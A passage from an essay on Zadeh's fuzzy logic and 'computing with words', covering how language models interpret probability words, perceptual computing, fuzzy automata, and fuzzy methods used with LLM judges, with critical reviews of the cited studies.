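Language models have learned words for probability from human writing, and several groups have compared how models and people interpret these words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain",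 but they gave higher numbers than people did for most of the others.

The differences are clearest in pairs of opposites. The numbers for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 85 for people and about 96 for the models, so the models were closer to treating the two words as exact complements. "Possible" caused the most disagreement among the models, as it does among people, some of whom read it as close to 0 and others as close to 50. The average was about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Asking the models to explain their answers usually made each model more consistent, but several of the stronger models became less consistent about "possible".

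Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number the word meant. They chose their baseline more carefully than Zwick had. Two random numbers between 0 and 100 differ by 33 on average, but a model that always answered 50 would miss by only 25 on average, so they required an average error below 25. GPT-5.5 missed by 4.5 on average. Four models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Mistral-7B, missed by more than 25.

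A language model's stated meaning for a word may differ from the way it uses the word. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human values for 115 phrases, each based on an average of 336 ratings, and used them to score the hedges in models' answers to questions. The scores helped predict which answers were right in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, they did worse than guessing.

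For each phrase, Duan and colleagues then found the number that best matched how often a model was right when it used that phrase. This is a measured meaning in the sense of Zadeh's probabilistic critics, since it comes entirely from use. But even a hesitant answer is usually right on easy questions, so the number depends on the questions as well as the word, much as "chance" meant one thing for ankles and another for flu shots. Under both methods, though, models use "possible" to express more confidence than people do, so a reader who gives the word its ordinary human meaning will underestimate how sure the model is.

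## Whether machines turned out to need the theory

Language models learned how people use "likely" and "possible" from ordinary text, without being given a membership function for either word. Zadeh had expected machines to need more help. In his 1999 article, he contrasted the successes of measurement with a list of failures. Nobody could build robots that moved as nimbly as animals, automate driving in heavy traffic, translate as well as a human interpreter, or write a program that summarized a non-trivial story. Models of the economy were poor, and no machine could compete with children across a wide range of tasks.

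Zadeh observed that these tasks deal mainly with perceptions, and cautiously suggested ("it may be argued") that machines failed at them because nobody had a method for computing with perceptions. But two years later he offered his theory to artificial intelligence researchers as a new direction, and enough time has passed to compare his suggestion with what happened.

### What became of the list

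Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers through traffic in San Francisco, Phoenix and other American cities. Language models translate between the major languages nearly as well as professionals, though they do worse in languages with little written text. They can also summarize a novel and answer questions about its plot.

All of these systems depend on statistical learning. A driverless taxi uses neural networks trained on recorded driving to recognize pedestrians and predict what other drivers will do. Most driverless taxis also carry radar and laser scanners that measure distances many times a second, to within a few centimetres. Driving in heavy traffic was Zadeh's example of a task people perform without measurements, but the machines that now do it make far more measurements than any human could.

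A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. After each guess, training slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the right continuation more probable. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) credits the success of these models to a research programme that goes back to work by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman in 1990. Models trained only to predict text are poor at conversation, and the public took little notice until OpenAI trained one further and released it as ChatGPT.

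If "tall" often appears near heights like 195 cm in a language model's training text and seldom near 165 cm, the model learns to assign the word a higher probability after the first height than after the second. These probabilities resemble a membership function on the likelihood interpretation, but nobody has to write the function down, and the model does not need to put sentences into the form "X isr R".

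According to the same commentary, a model trained only on prediction rarely produces an ungrammatical sentence, yet it seems unable to judge a sentence's grammar when asked. Young children also speak long before they can make such judgements. Vague words may work the same way, so a speaker or a machine could use "young" competently without being able to state a rule for it.

Zadeh's method was therefore not necessary for driving, translating or summarizing. A neural network is, in a loose sense, a method for computing with perceptions, and Zadeh was right that hand-written rules and exact figures would not be enough. But his remedy was a more expressive formal language, and somebody would still have had to translate each sentence into it. Learning from data removed that step.

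Economists still often fail to foresee recessions, a problem on the list that neither computing with words nor any other method has solved.

### Laskey's forecast

In September 2001, Laskey predicted that the big gains would come from working out how sensory data becomes language, rather than from calculating with finished sentences. She planned to study how animals process what they sense and how this leads to verbal summaries, and then to build computer models on the same principles. She thought probability and decision theory would quite likely be adequate for this.

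Her forecast held up better than Zadeh's suggestion. Programs trained on captioned pictures can now describe a photograph, which covers her example of getting from pixels to a remark about a roughly circular blob.

The details went differently, however. Engineers built the networks without a theory of how the brain does it, and researchers still understand only part of what happens inside them. She had expected the right way to reason with sentences to become obvious, but it did not, and developers had to train models separately to reason through long problems. She also thought it quite likely that ordinary computing would be inadequate and that machines would need quantum effects, but today's models run on conventional chips.

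The biggest surprise for her side of the argument is how much language models learned from text alone. They started with nothing but sentences, which she had suspected was a dead end, and their developers had no account of how the brain produces sentences. Zadeh was right that sentences were a good place to start, though the models learned statistical patterns from them rather than constraints.

### Vagueness and checking

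The success of these systems is weaker evidence about how to analyse vague statements. A language model works with probabilities of the next piece of text, and it could use them to imitate speakers who think in degrees of truth just as well as speakers who think in terms of uncertain thresholds.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) raises the possibility that models which reason step by step are "fuzzy reasoners" rather than probabilistic ones. It suggests that they treat truth as vague instead of uncertain because they lack sensory perception and common sense. This is only a suggestion, and it conflates missing information with borderline cases, which Zadeh kept apart.

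Zadeh's method still has one possible advantage in that other people can check the calculation. If a caller asks a language model whether Robert is home at 6:30, it may well give a sensible answer with reasons, but those reasons need not be what produced the answer. In the fuzzy calculation, the assumptions are written out, including the decision that "usually" starts at 0.6. A sceptic can change that number, or the minimum height in the Swedes problem, and see how the answer changes.

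Being able to inspect a calculation is a reason to write it down, but not a reason to prefer fuzzy logic, because a Bayesian calculation is just as open to inspection. People can also combine written calculations with language models by asking a model to write the calculation out.

### Machines that take words as input

While engineers were training neural networks, a smaller group of researchers took Zadeh's phrase "computing with words" literally. Mingsheng Ying, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, built a formal model from an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state as it reads inputs. In Ying's version, the inputs can be words, each a fuzzy set of ordinary inputs.

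Cao, Ying and Chen, in *Retraction and Generalized Extension of Computing with Words*, illustrated the idea with a gas cooker whose states are low, medium and high heat. The gas has five settings, and a "small" flow means setting 1 to degree 1, setting 2 to degree 0.5 and setting 3 to degree 0.1. Suppose that these three settings move the cooker from low to medium heat with degrees 0, 0.6 and 1 respectively. Ying's method takes the smaller of the two degrees for each setting, which gives 0, 0.5 and 0.1, and then the largest of these, so a "small" flow makes medium heat possible to degree 0.5. The method applies the extension principle with the machine in place of a formula.

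Ying started from a machine that handles exact inputs and worked out what it should do with words. Cao and his co-authors started instead with an expert's statement of what the machine does for a few words. Their method then uses if-then rules like those of fuzzy control to work out what it does for exact inputs and for every other word. They acknowledge that this requires many extra computations, and that the expert chooses the words and the machine's responses from experience or intuition.

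Cao, Xia and Ying explained why the filling-in matters in *Probabilistic automata for computing with words*. A designer can specify only a few words, but a machine that accepts one word should also accept slightly different ones, so the list of inputs never ends. In their example, an expert says that a firm in a good situation will stay in one with probability 0.9 if it invests in projects A and B with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Someone may want to know what happens at 0.75 and 0.25, which the expert didn't mention.

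This second paper builds the same kind of machine with probability distributions as the words. If the degrees for "small" are rescaled to sum to 1, the three settings have probabilities of 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.0625. If the cooker's responses are also read as probabilities, the chance of medium heat is 0.3125 × 0.6 + 0.0625 × 1 = 0.25, whereas the fuzzy version gave a degree of 0.5. Because the mathematics works either way, it cannot settle whether words are fuzzy sets or probability distributions, and neither paper tests its machine against how people use words.

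### Perceptual computing

Fuzzy control remains the most successful practical use of Zadeh's ideas, but it does not use the theory of perceptions. The theory's closest thing to a working product is perceptual computing, which Jerry Mendel of the University of Southern California developed with Dongrui Wu and others. It aims to help people reach a judgement from ratings given in words, which is a narrower purpose than that of Zadeh's theory.

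The first step is to build a codebook. A group of people say where each word begins and ends on a scale from 0 to 10. Since they disagree, each word gets a band of membership degrees instead of a single curve. In one codebook for battery life, a value of 3 is "low" to a degree between 0.11 and 0.81. The program then combines the words that a user has chosen, usually by a weighted average of their bands, and turns the result back into a word or a ranking. None of this requires the search over unknown distributions that made Zadeh's own problems take so much computation.

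*An empirical study of Computing With Words approaches* (Gupta and Muhuri, 2020) compares perceptual computing with three simpler methods. The first uses evenly spaced triangular fuzzy sets that are not based on surveys. The second uses only each word's place in an ordered list and rounds to a whole place at every step. The third, the 2-tuple method of Francisco Herrera and Luis Martínez, averages the places and keeps the remainder. For example, ratings in places 1, 2, 3, 3 and 2 average 2.2, which the method reports as the second word plus 0.2.

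In the test, twenty-five people played two computer games at six processor speeds, and rated battery life, performance, how interesting the game was and how long they had played. Each method then used the ratings to recommend a speed for each player. Gupta and Muhuri report that the simpler methods failed to recommend the correct speed in 16 to 76 per cent of cases.

In these figures, however, "correct" means the speed that perceptual computing recommended, so its own score had to be 100 per cent, and the other methods' scores measure how often they agreed with it. One player rated two speeds the same except that the slower was one step better for performance and the faster was one step higher for time spent. The three simpler methods scored the two speeds equally and chose the slower one to save power. Perceptual computing gave them 5.99 and 6.30 and chose the faster. The comparison does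 not show which speed the player would have preferred.

A second comparison used three mobile games, and 25 players said in words how much each criterion mattered to them. Perceptual computing's satisfaction ratings were 26 to 45 per cent higher than those of the triangular sets, but only about 3 or 4 per cent higher than those of the 2-tuple method. Again there was no outside standard, because each method calculated the satisfaction ratings for its own recommendations. The triangular and list-based methods also used 15 to 22 per cent less power, which Gupta and Muhuri attributed to wrong recommendations.

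The scale they gave the simpler methods is also odd. It runs from "unimportant" to "important" to "more or less important" to "very important", which ranks "more or less important" above "important". Few English speakers would agree with that order, which is a flaw in a test of computing with words.

Gupta and Muhuri also compared three techniques for turning the survey answers into bands. One produced bands about a third less fuzzy than another, and they recommended different techniques for groups and for individuals. But all three techniques led to the same recommended processor speeds.

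### Ranking four students

Rating people is a natural use for such methods. Gupta and Muhuri (2020), in *Perceptual reasoning based solution methodology for linguistic optimization problems*, ranked four master's students whose results ran from "very poor" to "very good". On the mid-semester tests in five core subjects, perceptual computing and the 2-tuple method put the students in the same order. A simple average of the words' places on the list also gives that order and takes a minute by hand.

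The methods disagreed when the ranking also covered the final tests and two elective subjects. The 2-tuple method kept the earlier order, but perceptual computing put the first student above the third, although the first had done badly in most core subjects and the third had done well. If "very poor" counts as 1 and "very good" as 5, the first student's fourteen results add up to 31 and the third's to 45. The first student came out ahead because the ranking compares the electives first and uses the core subjects only to break ties. That rule is unrelated to how the words are represented, but it changed the order more than anything else in the calculation.

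The words also came from the university's numerical exam marks, so Zadeh's *don't know* rationale, which was for cases in which nobody has good figures, did not apply. The most direct check would have been to compare each ranking with one based on the original marks.

### Fuzzy sets inside language models

Zadeh's method requires someone to supply the membership functions, which a language model can now do. *Fuzzy Reasoning Chain (FRC)* (2025), by researchers at Southwest Petroleum University and the telecommunications company China Unicom, uses this approach to judge whether a text is positive or negative. The model gives each phrase a degree of membership in each class, and the two degrees need not add up to 1.

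The paper gives two example reviews. One describes a film that was wonderful but had a terrible ending, and the other calls a plot a bit plain but the film acceptable overall. If the model has to split a probability between "positive" and "negative", both reviews get 0.5 for each. With membership degrees, the mixed review gets 0.905 for each and the lukewarm one gets 0.425 for each. The degrees therefore distinguish two reviews that had identical probabilities, and the paper reports better performance on ambiguous texts.

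It doesn't depend on fuzzy logic, though. One could ask separately for the probability that a reader would find praise in the review and the probability that a reader would find criticism, and those two numbers need not add up to 1 either. The 0.5 comes from forcing the model to choose between two labels when both apply.

Kafantaris (2026), in *LLM for the development of FCM*, used a language model to build a fuzzy cognitive map, a network that shows how strongly each factor raises or lowers another. The model, Qwen2.5-32B, extracted quantities from TripAdvisor hotel reviews, and the resulting map predicts how satisfied each guest was. Kafantaris then compared the predictions with the guests' star ratings, which the map had no access to. This is a better test than Gupta and Muhuri's, because the ratings do not come from the method being tested. Even a close match would not show how much the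 map adds to what the language model could have guessed from the review alone.

Other researchers use language models as judges. *LLM-as-a-Fuzzy-Judge* (2025) combines fuzzy logic with a language model fine-tuned to assess clinical skills. In *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026), He, Smirnov and colleagues gave language models 620 pairs of answers to questions in mathematics, programming, law and other subjects, and counted how often each model picked the answer known to be better.

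In the simplest condition, the model scored each answer as a whole. In another, it broke the judgement into criteria, compared their importance in pairs on a scale from 1 to 9, and weighted them accordingly. This is the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty devised for human decision-makers. The fuzzy version turns each comparison into a triangular fuzzy number and narrows it according to the model's stated confidence. If a score of 5 starts as a triangle from 4 to 6, a confidence of 0.8 narrows it to 4.8 to 5.2. The method finally averages the three corners of each weight into a single number, which probably cancels much of the effect.

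The smallest gpt-oss model, with 20 billion parameters, was right 69.8 per cent of the time when it scored answers as a whole on a ten-point scale. The fuzzy criteria raised this to 75.4 per cent, and combining them with the whole-answer scores raised it to 77.6. But the same combination with non-fuzzy criteria reached 76.95 per cent. The difference is four pairs out of 620, so nearly all of the improvement came from the criteria and the combining rather than the fuzziness.

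The gains also shrank as the judges improved. Qwen3.5-35B, the strongest model in the study, scored 87.4 per cent on the same scale without any criteria, and between 85.5 and 87.2 per cent with them, whether or not they were fuzzy.
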